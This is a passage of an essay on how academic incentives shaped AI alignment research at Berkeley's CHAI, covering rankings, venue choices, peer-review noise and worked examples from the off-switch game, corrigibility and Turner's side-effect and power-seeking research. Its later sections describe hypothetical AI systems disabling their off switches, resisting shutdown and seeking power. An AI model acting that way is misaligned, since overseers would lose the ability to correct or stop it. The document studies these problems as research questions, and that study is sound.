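The formula favours breadth. With two areas, 10 points in each give a score of 11, while 50 points in one and none in the other give about 7.1. An ML paper is therefore worth less to a department that already has many. Suppose a department has 50 points in machine learning and 5 in algorithms, and the ranking covers all 27 areas that Luo lists. A new professor who brings 10 ML points raises the score by 0.7%. One who brings 3.3 points in algorithms, about the same amount of work by Luo's estimate, raises it by 1.6%. If the department starts with only 5 points in machine learning, the same 10 ML points raise the score by 3.7%. Departments that are weak in machine learning therefore gain the most from hiring people with ML papers, and the site gives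 them no reason to value alignment work published elsewhere.

Some departments care about CSRankings. The University at Buffalo and the University of Utah have presented it favourably on their websites. *GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) states that rankings widely influence prospective students and university administrators, and a critical blog post, *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), argued that people adjust their careers and publications to improve such numbers. None of these sources documents a committee choosing a candidate because of CSRankings. The site's defence is that professors were already trying to publish at these venues, which suggests the ranking strengthened an existing preference more than it created one.

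### Quality and quantity in practice

In *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (2015), a CRA memo on judging job candidates by their best one or two publications, Friedman and Schneider wrote that success should not be "primarily a matter of numbers". CRA's *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) still had a section on the increased quantity of publications.

Some evidence suggests that committees consider more than the number of papers. According to Blackburn and colleagues, authors at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford published about as much as authors elsewhere, yet other departments hired many graduates of those four universities. The graduates' papers may have been better, or the departments may have been swayed by the universities' reputations. The publication data cover only ACM-sponsored conferences, which excludes all three ML conferences.

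However, publication counts helped predict placement even after Way and colleagues controlled for prestige, and Boston University openly values sustained output. None of this evidence shows whether committees follow the CRA's advice, because none of it compares candidates whose best papers are equally good but whose publication lists differ in length.

A student has to choose a research question without knowing what a hiring committee will count. Two excellent conference papers on alignment would be enough on their own under Friedman and Schneider's rule, but many AI candidates on the same shortlist would have about five first-author papers. The rule is also based on publications, so it does little to help a student whose best work is an argument that no conference has accepted.

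## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and its choice of venues

CHAI's doctoral students chose their research questions inside a mainstream AI laboratory, under professors who wanted to change how the whole field designs its systems. The centre's progress reports are the fullest record of what the students published. The reports are also promotional because CHAI depends on donations, so they are better evidence of where papers appeared than of why they appeared there.

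### A centre inside Berkeley's AI laboratory

CHAI opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Four years later, according to Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, five staff, and about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. Russell adds that CHAI had branches at Michigan and Cornell and was funded mainly by gifts. It held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, according to Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*.

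Most academic groups depend on grants recommended by reviewers, who usually come from the same field and look at applicants' past papers. CHAI depended less on those reviewers. Its donors may also have wanted papers, but pressure to publish at particular conferences more likely came from advisors or future employers.

CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), and before the pandemic its students shared BAIR's floor with students who had no connection to alignment. Several CHAI professors served on BAIR's admissions committee, which saw more and more applicants mention CHAI. A record six new doctoral students joined in autumn 2020 to work with Russell and Anca Dragan, who studies how robots interact with people. CHAI offered them weekly seminars and its own graduate courses, but Russell writes that the students valued the informal side more, including contact with other BAIR students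 and the "freedom to pursue morally-driven research". New students could choose an unusual subject, but they worked beside people who were writing ordinary machine learning papers and would have picked up the field's publishing customs from them.

Much of their work concerned the assistance game. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it even if they specified it badly. In an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, introduced the assistance game with Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2016, within months of CHAI's opening.

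### A tally of the first four years

The "Specific outputs" list in Russell's 2020 report contains three books and 20 papers and reports. The tally below covers only the papers and reports. It uses the venues given in the list and groups the works by question, mostly following the list's headings. The list leaves out the Michigan and Cornell groups, so the tally does too.

| Question | ML conferences | Other conferences | Journals | Workshops and preprints | Total |
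|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining and solving assistance games | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shutdown and obedience | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Learning what people want | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Shared control and cooperation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weaknesses of trained systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey of existential risks from AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Nine of the 20 papers appeared at the ML conferences: five at NeurIPS, two at ICML and two at ICLR. The six at other conferences include two at IJCAI and two at the main conference on human-robot interaction (HRI). Only one was a workshop paper. One of the two preprints was under review in September 2020 and appeared at NeurIPS that December, bringing the total at the ML conferences to ten, or half the papers.

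CHAI listed no forum posts among its research outputs, though its students did write for the forums. The most visible example was the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research that Rohin Shah started as a doctoral student and that also ran on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. CHAI counted the newsletter separately, as one of its effects on the research community.

More than half the papers are about how a machine can learn what people want. Researchers can test a proposed method for this on a simulated task or with volunteers, and compare it with earlier methods. The two papers on shutdown and obedience went to IJCAI, and the survey of existential risks stayed a preprint. Sorting the papers by research question is a matter of judgement and the numbers are small, so the split is only suggestive, but the venue totals do not depend on how the papers are sorted.

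The list is also a selection, made up of the papers CHAI chose to present as its main results. The report's appendix contains about 180 works by people connected with CHAI, this time including those at Michigan and Cornell. Going by the venues it gives, only about 20 appeared at the ML conferences, fewer than the nearly 30 at robotics conferences. Adding the general AI conferences AAAI, IJCAI and UAI brings the total to about 70, well under half. Much of the rest is cognitive science, game theory and logic, by professors such as the psychologist Tom Griffiths and the game theorist Joseph Halpern, who published where their own colleagues would read them. ML conferences were thus the favoured venue for CHAI's selected papers, but only one of many venues for the centre as a whole.

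### Output after 2020

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) states that CHAI researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Excluding papers labeled as workshop papers, the publication list includes at least 25 at the three ML conferences: 16 at NeurIPS, five at ICLR and four at ICML. If all of these are among the 54, they make up at least 46% of the total, almost the same share as in the earlier tally.

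Not all 25 papers are about alignment. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, for example, tests language models' knowledge of dozens of subjects. Others come close to the forums' old concerns. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a theoretical paper about machines that try to keep their options open, received a spotlight at NeurIPS in 2021.

Russell reports that student researchers alone published 32 papers in the year to April 2023. In the best known, at ICML 2023, CHAI researchers and their collaborators beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that no competent human player would fall for. Russell's report lists *The Expertise Problem*, a paper on learning from specialised feedback, under NeurIPS 2022, but elsewhere credits it with an award at a NeurIPS workshop. Some other papers listed under a conference's name may also have been workshop papers, so the figure of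 at least 25 is uncertain.

More recent output is harder to measure. CHAI's news page names a conference or workshop for five papers, mostly from 2024. Four appeared at workshops, three of them at NeurIPS and one at a conference on computational linguistics, and the fifth appeared at ICML. The page also announces an essay on care and AI alignment by Brian Christian, an author affiliated with CHAI, in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. This list is weak evidence that CHAI had moved away from the main conferences, because the page includes only what someone chose to announce, and several of the workshop papers were by interns, visiting students or postdoctoral researchers on short stays, who had less time for a full conference paper.

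### The reason CHAI gives

Russell explains the choice of venue in a passage on promoting the new model. CHAI wanted its model to become the normal approach among mainstream researchers, and worried that it would otherwise stay within a "relatively small and cloistered" AI safety community. Believing that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", CHAI "targeted most of our research papers at the most selective mainstream" conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. The report names NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI, UAI and HRI, and 14 of the 20 papers in the tally appeared at one of these six.

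"Legitimacy building" is one of four goals the report sets for CHAI's wider influence on AI researchers. If CHAI's members said openly in papers and talks that they wanted to reduce risks from AI, other researchers would find it easier to take up the subject, publish on it and apply for grants.

This is a strategy of persuasion, and there is no mention of degrees, jobs or tenure in the passage. Some of CHAI's other work fits the strategy but did not give students conference papers for their CVs. Russell wrote a general-audience book, *Human Compatible*, partly to begin converting AI researchers to his view. He and Peter Norvig also put the new model into the fourth edition of their textbook, which nearly 1,500 universities use.

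The aim of persuading other researchers could also explain some of the papers' content. Russell thought it unlikely that most AI researchers would abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. He planned to look for that evidence in recommender systems, digital assistants and household robots. A centre with this aim would have reason to produce experiments and working systems even if its students did not have to look for jobs.

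The explanation has weaknesses as evidence. Russell and his staff wrote it four years after CHAI opened, when most of the papers were already out, so it may have been a justification after the fact. Russell's 2022 report repeats the passage word for word, along with the staff numbers from 2020, so it shows that the position was still official but is not independent evidence for it.

Neither report shows that the strategy worked. CHAI believed its papers had helped make AI safety respectable, but gave no data on other researchers' opinions. The closest evidence comes from its annual workshop, which grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020. Slightly more than half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result. But CHAI chose participants from recommendations by earlier ones, so most probably needed little persuading.

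### How CHAI introduces its graduates

The same 2020 report profiles four former students whom CHAI expected to contribute to alignment. Each profile opens with the person's new employer and a row of publication statistics linked to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The last statistic is the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

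| Graduate | Post | Publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford, assistant professor | 62 | 1,201 | 17 |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton, assistant professor | 36 | 697 | 14 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, assistant professor | 33 | 519 | 10 |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind, research scientist | 7 | 72 | 4 |

A hiring committee would look for these numbers first, though they would be of little use to a reader who cared only about the value of the research. CHAI evidently expected its readers, perhaps including donors, to judge young researchers by the usual academic standards, and it presented its graduates accordingly. This does not show that anyone at CHAI told students to choose questions that would raise their counts.

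CHAI also had its own reasons to want its students to become professors. Russell hoped that more universities would found centres on large-scale risks from AI, and the places he lists as promising include Stanford, Princeton and MIT, where the three professors in the table worked or had accepted posts. Placing graduates was partly a way to persuade the field, because a student with a strong publication list could become a professor and teach the new model to others.

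The counts come from September 2020, after some of the four had been hired, so they don't show what a university required. Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017, and 44 of her papers date from July 2016 or later, many of which probably appeared after Stanford chose her. Hadfield-Menell's figures are closest to what a hiring committee saw, because he had only recently accepted his post.

CHAI judged that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 and 12 of Fisac's 21 were directly related to its research goals. Both worked on robots and self-driving cars, so a department could have hired either as a roboticist without taking a view on alignment.

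### Hadfield-Menell and Shah

Hadfield-Menell is a clearer test, because he presented himself to employers as an alignment researcher. As far as Russell and his staff knew, he was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI and the new model. No other source confirms this, and CHAI had an interest in believing it. If they were right, alignment had become an acceptable subject for a job talk by 2020, at least for a candidate whose papers on it other researchers had cited.

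Shah had seven publications to Hadfield-Menell's 33 and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Whoever wrote his profile seems to have thought that this count understated his work, and added that it leaves out more than 100 issues of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which had over 1,700 subscribers. He and a team that grew to 12 people had summarised almost 1,500 papers for it.

Hadfield-Menell published many papers and became a professor, while Shah spent time on a newsletter and went to a company. Their paths illustrate career requirements less neatly when only ML papers count, because each has three papers at the ML conferences in the report's appendix, two as first author. Hadfield-Menell's were at NeurIPS in 2016 and 2017 and ICML in 2018, and Shah's were all from 2019, one at each conference. The appendix covers only 18 of Hadfield-Menell's 33 publications and five of Shah's seven, so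 either may have had more.

On this record, most of the gap between 33 and seven came from other venues. Hadfield-Menell's works in the appendix include papers at IJCAI, robotics conferences and a conference on AI and ethics, as well as workshop papers and preprints. His best-known papers were also two or three years older than Shah's, so they had more time to be cited. MIT's committee may have cared about the number of papers, his role in helping to create the assistance game, or his letters, and the figures don't show which.

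Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis (the automatic writing of computer programs). He joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that alignment mattered, which left him about three years in the field. Nothing in CHAI's reports indicates that he applied for professorships, so his seven publications are not evidence that a university turned him down. His case shows that DeepMind would hire an alignment researcher with a short publication list, and a student who knew this would have had less reason to publish many papers.

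### A proof that went to a logic journal

One paper in the tally does not fit with either building an ML career or trying to persuade ML researchers. Its author, Andrew Critch, is a mathematician who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and took leave to help launch CHAI. According to Timelines, he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

The paper is about computer programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose each of two programs follows the rule "search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if you find one". A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s offers a way for them to reach a decision, even though the rule seems circular because each decision depends on the other. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.

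1. If a proof of C exists, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. So if C is provable, C is true.
2. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove step 1 itself.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C.
4. A proof of C therefore exists, the programs find it, and they cooperate.

The argument assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length. A real computer must stop searching at some point, so step 1 can fail because a proof may exist but be too long to find. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length, and used it to show that two programs with limited resources can still cooperate.

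Researchers at MIRI had conjectured this result but, according to Russell, found it hard to formalise with the rigour peer review requires. Critch developed his proof at MIRI and took it through peer review after moving to CHAI. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

CHAI therefore supported at least one piece of research that came from outside the academic tradition and had no experiments, and that research did not have to become an ML paper. A logic journal could judge the proof better than most ML reviewers could, though few ML researchers would see it there. Peer review still mattered to CHAI, since MIRI could have issued the proof as a technical report instead.

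Critch already had a doctorate in mathematics and held a staff position, so unlike his younger colleagues he had no thesis committee to satisfy and no tenure case to prepare. He was also first author of the survey of existential risks, written with David Krueger, that stayed a preprint. The two papers in the tally furthest from the ML conferences thus came from a staff scientist. This is what one would expect if career requirements mattered to students, or if a logician simply kept doing logic, and two papers are too few to separate these explanations.

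### Where the graduates went

The universities and companies that hired CHAI's students give some idea of whose requirements the students had to meet. The table covers 18 people whom its sources identify as former doctoral students. The sources are CHAI's *Our People*, as of September 2026, and Russell's 2023 report, which supplies Andrea Bajcsy's post.

| Type of employer | Former doctoral students and last reported posts |
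|---|---|
| Universities | Professors: Sadigh (Stanford), Fisac (Princeton), Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon). Postdoctoral researcher: Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |
| Companies | Shah, Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind); Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI); Smitha Milli (Meta); Thanard Kurutach (Cruise); Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| AI safety organisations | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI); Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety); Lawrence Chan (METR); Daniel Filan (MATS) |

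Several of these posts may be out of date. In September 2026 Hadfield-Menell's entry still gave July 2021 as his future start date at MIT, and Filan's listed him as both a research manager and a doctoral student. The page also listed 20 current doctoral students, including two who had started in 2019 and were well past Berkeley's norm of 11 semesters.

Of the 18 people in the table, four became professors, eight went to companies and five went to organisations that work on AI safety. Two of these organisations, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, have former CHAI students as founder or director. Three of the four professors were among the graduates CHAI profiled in 2020. The fourth, Bajcsy, was the only professor among the 14 people CHAI did not profile.

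Faculty hiring committees therefore decided the careers of only a minority of CHAI's students. This weakens the idea that their standards controlled what CHAI published, but less than the count suggests, because students choose their questions years before they know where they will work, and a student who wants to keep the option of a professorship has to build the record for it from the start. Some of those who left universities had first held postdoctoral posts. Russell reports that Gilbert took one at Cornell Tech and Gates one at Stanford when they finished in 2021, and Milli held one before joining Meta.

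Postdoctoral researchers are usually more committed to academic careers, and at least two of CHAI's became professors: Karthika Mohan at Oregon State University and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California. Both had earned their doctorates elsewhere. Mohan works on causal inference and missing data, and Bıyık on robots that learn from human feedback. A computer science department would have recognised these subjects before CHAI existed.

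## How an alignment question becomes a conference paper

CHAI sent its main papers to mainstream conferences to persuade the field, and its students also needed papers to find jobs. For both purposes, researchers had to turn a worry about future machines into a paper of about eight pages that a few anonymous reviewers would accept. This usually takes five steps. No conference requires them, and researchers don't always follow this order, but each step helps for reasons found in the conferences' instructions to reviewers.

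### Five steps from a worry to a paper

Suppose a student worries that a very capable AI system might stop people from switching it off. The full argument depends on predictions, such as that someone will build a system able to foresee its own shutdown and will give it the wrong goal. A reviewer who doubts either prediction can dismiss the paper, so the student starts by stating the problem without them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) mention superhuman machines in the introduction and acknowledge that people disagree about the danger. They then ask the narrower question of when a robot that could disable its own off switch has a reason to leave it alone. Readers can check the answer even if they never expect superhuman AI.

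Reviewers look for claims they can check. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reprints the instructions NeurIPS gave its reviewers in 2014, two years before CHAI opened. Reviewers had to consider whether theoretical analysis or experimental results supported a paper's claims, and a short paper can hardly support a forecast about superhuman machines with either. ICML's *Review Form* for 2022 also included a question about relevance, which is easier to defend for research on robots in general than for research on a machine that may never exist.

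The student then needs a formal model or a small environment. A formal model specifies who can act, what each party knows and what each outcome is worth. A small environment is a simple simulated world, such as a grid of squares on which a software agent moves. Without one of these, the paper is an essay, and under the 2014 instructions reviewers had to ask whether a submission was complete or "merely a position paper".

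Finding a baseline, an earlier method to compare with the new one, is often harder. NeurIPS reviewers had to ask how a paper differed from previous work and whether it addressed a difficult problem better than earlier research. ICML asks its reviewers about missing prior work, and gives the example of a paper that compares its fast algorithm with a slow one but omits a better algorithm from the year before. This check suits an established problem with many competing methods, but a new alignment problem may have none, so researchers often use the field's ordinary approach as the baseline. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compared a robot that is unsure of its objective with a conventional one that takes its objective for granted.

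The comparison has to produce a theorem or a measured gain. In 2014 reviewers considered whether a paper advanced the state of the art "in a demonstrable way". This requirement probably affects which questions students choose, because a student who cannot imagine the theorem or measurement has good reason to work on something else.

Finally, the paper has to fit the page limit. In 2026, ICML allows eight pages for the main body and unlimited pages for references and appendices. Long proofs can go in an appendix, but the motivation, model, result and comparison must fit in the eight pages, so researchers leave out complications. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several that they left for later, including a cost for disabling the switch and a second human. Each of these could become a separate paper, which helps researchers who need several.

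The instructions do leave some room for unusual work. In 2014 reviewers also gave each paper an impact score, so they could flag work that might open a new direction even if its evaluation was too limited. In 2026 NeurIPS lets authors label a paper as "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas too broad to validate in a single paper, or as "Negative Results". But it warns that concept papers must be highly original and significant, and it expects most submissions to fall under "General".

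### When two committees review the same paper

A student who follows all five steps may still have the paper rejected, because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice by sending the same papers to two committees.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the conference's program chairs in 2014, had two groups independently review 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions, about 10%. They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both groups covered the same range of expertise. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each group. Four of the papers did not complete the process.

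Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version as program chairs in 2021, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They duplicated 10% of the submissions and assigned each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom they split at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

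| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

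Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Only a minority of the chairs replied. Some authors also put much more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have affected the results.

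NeurIPS highlights a few accepted papers as talks ("orals") or "spotlights", and these choices were even less consistent. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Reviewing does not seem to have become less consistent as the field has grown. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used a statistical model to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The model is less reliable than an experiment, and one version predicted too little disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 results.

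### Why several modest papers are safer

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated why reviewers' scores vary. After correcting for reviewers who were consistently generous or harsh, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from a judgement of the paper that all its reviewers shared. The other half came from individual reviewers' opinions.

With these estimates, a paper's chance of acceptance can be calculated from its true rank among all submissions. The calculation assumes that the conference averages three reviewers' scores and accepts the top 23% of papers, and that both quality and opinion follow a normal distribution.

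| True rank of the paper | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 5% from the top | 92% |
| 10% from the top | 77% |
| 20% from the top | 49% |
| 30% from the top | 28% |
| In the middle | 7% |

Suppose a student could spend the same years on either one ambitious paper that ranks 5% from the top or three modest ones that each rank 20% from the top. The ambitious paper has a 92% chance of acceptance in one round of submission, but it can add only one line to a CV. The three modest papers have an 87% chance of at least one acceptance and a 49% chance of at least two. If the ambitious project also has a 30% chance of producing nothing, the student's chance of an accepted paper falls to 64%.

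An employer that counts papers would favour the three modest papers even if reviewers never made mistakes. Reviewers' mistakes add to the advantage, because any single submission might be rejected and weaker papers might be accepted. Perfect reviewers would reject every paper ranked 30% from the top, but with real reviewers, three such papers have a 63% chance of at least one acceptance.

Students cannot easily tell which of their projects will rank near the top. In 2021 the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time.

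Reviewers may judge ambitious papers less consistently than others. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 for overall quality but only 0.27 for potential impact, which is what a student working on an unusual question would most want reviewers to see. Reviewers also seemed to respond to clarity. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their quality scores did, and suspected that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers. A small formal model is easier to explain clearly than a broad argument about the future.

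*Development of Computer Science Disciplines* (Pham, Klamma and Jarke, 2011) reports a stronger claim by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Selective conferences accept the great papers and reject the worst, but most submissions fall in between. Fortnow argued that competition among these favors "safe papers (incremental and technical)". This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The two NeurIPS experiments show that review is noisy, but they don't show that it is biased against new directions, because neither compared safe papers with unusual ones. The 2021 results also suggest that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary.

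Rejection often only delays publication. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them, including 427 in other publications. One had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted. A long project can therefore recover from bad luck if its author has time to resubmit it, but resubmissions add to reviewers' workload. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) describes a possible vicious cycle in which a heavier workload lowers the quality of reviews, which leads authors to resubmit more papers.

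Because the results are so noisy, Cortes and Lawrence warned against judging researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences. They were most concerned about people early in their careers, who have had few chances for luck to even out.

### From corrigibility to the off-switch game

The off-switch paper began as a response to *Corrigibility*, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky presented at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2015. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares and his co-authors tried to modify an agent's existing utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling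 its off switch and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, all at Berkeley, started instead from a small assistance game in which the robot is unsure what the human wants. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +5 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, but the robot does not.

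| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +5 | −5 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfectly rational human | +5 | 0 | 3 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot gains 2 by waiting instead of acting at once, so it has a reason to leave the switch working, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch.

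The paper's first theorem generalises this result. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts: the expected harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions (0.4 × 5 = 2) and the expected benefit of the good actions the human allows (0.6 × 5 = 3). Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly better. The underlying principle, which economists call the value of information, is that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

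The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions contribute 0.6 × 5 × (1 − e), and bad actions that the human allows subtract 0.4 × 5 × e, so waiting is worth 3 − 5e. At e = 0.4 this equals 1, the value of acting at once, and above that rate the robot does better by bypassing the human. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.5.

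Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. In the example, β = 5 gives an error rate of about 27%, and waiting is worth about 1.7. The robot should stop deferring once β exceeds about 12.3. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to have a big red off switch.

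The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the human's judgement. Suppose the action is worth −5, but the robot is certain that it is worth +5. If the robot believes the human is perfectly rational, it expects the human to allow the action, so it values acting and waiting equally at 5 and gains nothing by waiting. If it believes that the human makes mistakes 1% of the time, it values waiting at only 4.95, so it bypasses the switch and takes a harmful action that the human needed to stop.

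CHAI acknowledged this weakness. Russell wrote in his 2020 report that the paper does not fully resolve the problem, because a system that starts with mistaken assumptions could come to believe it knows human preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown. He still thought the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss by showing which assumptions the solution needs.

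Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less valuable to its user, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also noted that their robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. In the example, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would get the full 3 without waiting, so it would no longer need the human.

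The conversion made the problem much more precise by turning a discussion of whether machines would resist shutdown into an inequality. The inequality shows how uncertain the robot must be, and how reliable the human must be, for deferring to be the robot's better choice. But the game is a single decision with one human and one robot. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors recognise that real situations might involve deception, physical coercion and complicated interactions over time, and they treat the game as a simplified model of them. The biggest loss concerns mistakes by the designers. Soares and his co-authors wanted an agent that would accept shutdown whatever its utility function, whereas the robot in the game accepts it only while it believes that the human may know better.

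*The Off-Switch Game* appeared at IJCAI in 2017, and other researchers soon examined its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game so that nature first draws the value of the action, a standard way to model hidden information in game theory. It also describes a tradeoff in how uncertain a designer should make the robot. A robot that is too sure of itself and expects people to be irrational has less reason to allow shutdown, while one that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use.

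At the same IJCAI, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell published *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, which showed that a robot serves people best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell concluded from this result that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions. Within two years, a workshop paper about one broad problem had led to at least three narrower papers that other researchers could check and extend.

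### Alex Turner and side effects

Alex Turner's doctorate at Oregon State University shows the same process over a whole degree. He started in autumn 2016 and first worked on computational chemistry. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, and he found a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety.

Turner's first major project was about side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase if the reward doesn't account for the vase. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes the robot for changing how well it could achieve other goals.

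The designer gives the agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. The average size of the difference is the penalty. In its simplest form, the agent then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty,

where λ determines how cautious it is.

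Suppose a shortcut past the vase earns a reward of 1 and a detour earns 0.8. If the robot does nothing, it could achieve scores of 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals. The detour leaves both scores unchanged. The shortcut breaks the vase, which lowers the second score to 2. The differences are 0 and 4, so the penalty is their average, 2. With λ = 0.2, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is less than 0.8, so the robot takes the detour.

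AUP penalizes increases as well as decreases in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. It therefore discourages an agent from disabling its off switch, since doing so usually lets the agent achieve more on almost any goal. This connects the method to corrigibility, although AUP contains no model of a human or of what a human wants.

Turner first tested AUP in small gridworlds. He and his colleagues then applied it to SafeLife, a more complicated game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program generated from the game's images without human guidance. Their paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, received a spotlight at NeurIPS in 2020.

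Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) met reviewers' usual demands. It replaced the vague idea of having too much impact on the world with a penalty that an agent can calculate, and researchers could compare agents with and without it. But it measured impact only as a change in the agent's own ability to achieve chosen auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Success in a grid-based game is also weak evidence that the penalty would work on a system that can plan around it or influence the people who set it.

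In 2022, after defending his thesis, Turner called the method "pointless for AGI alignment", meaning the alignment of systems with general, human-level abilities. He was still impressed that preserving one random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment. Another researcher who had worked on impact measures agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, except for clarifying ideas.

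### The power-seeking theorems

Turner's other main project started from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's informal argument in 2008 that self-preservation would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Russell's version was that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Turner thought this should be provable, and he set out to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

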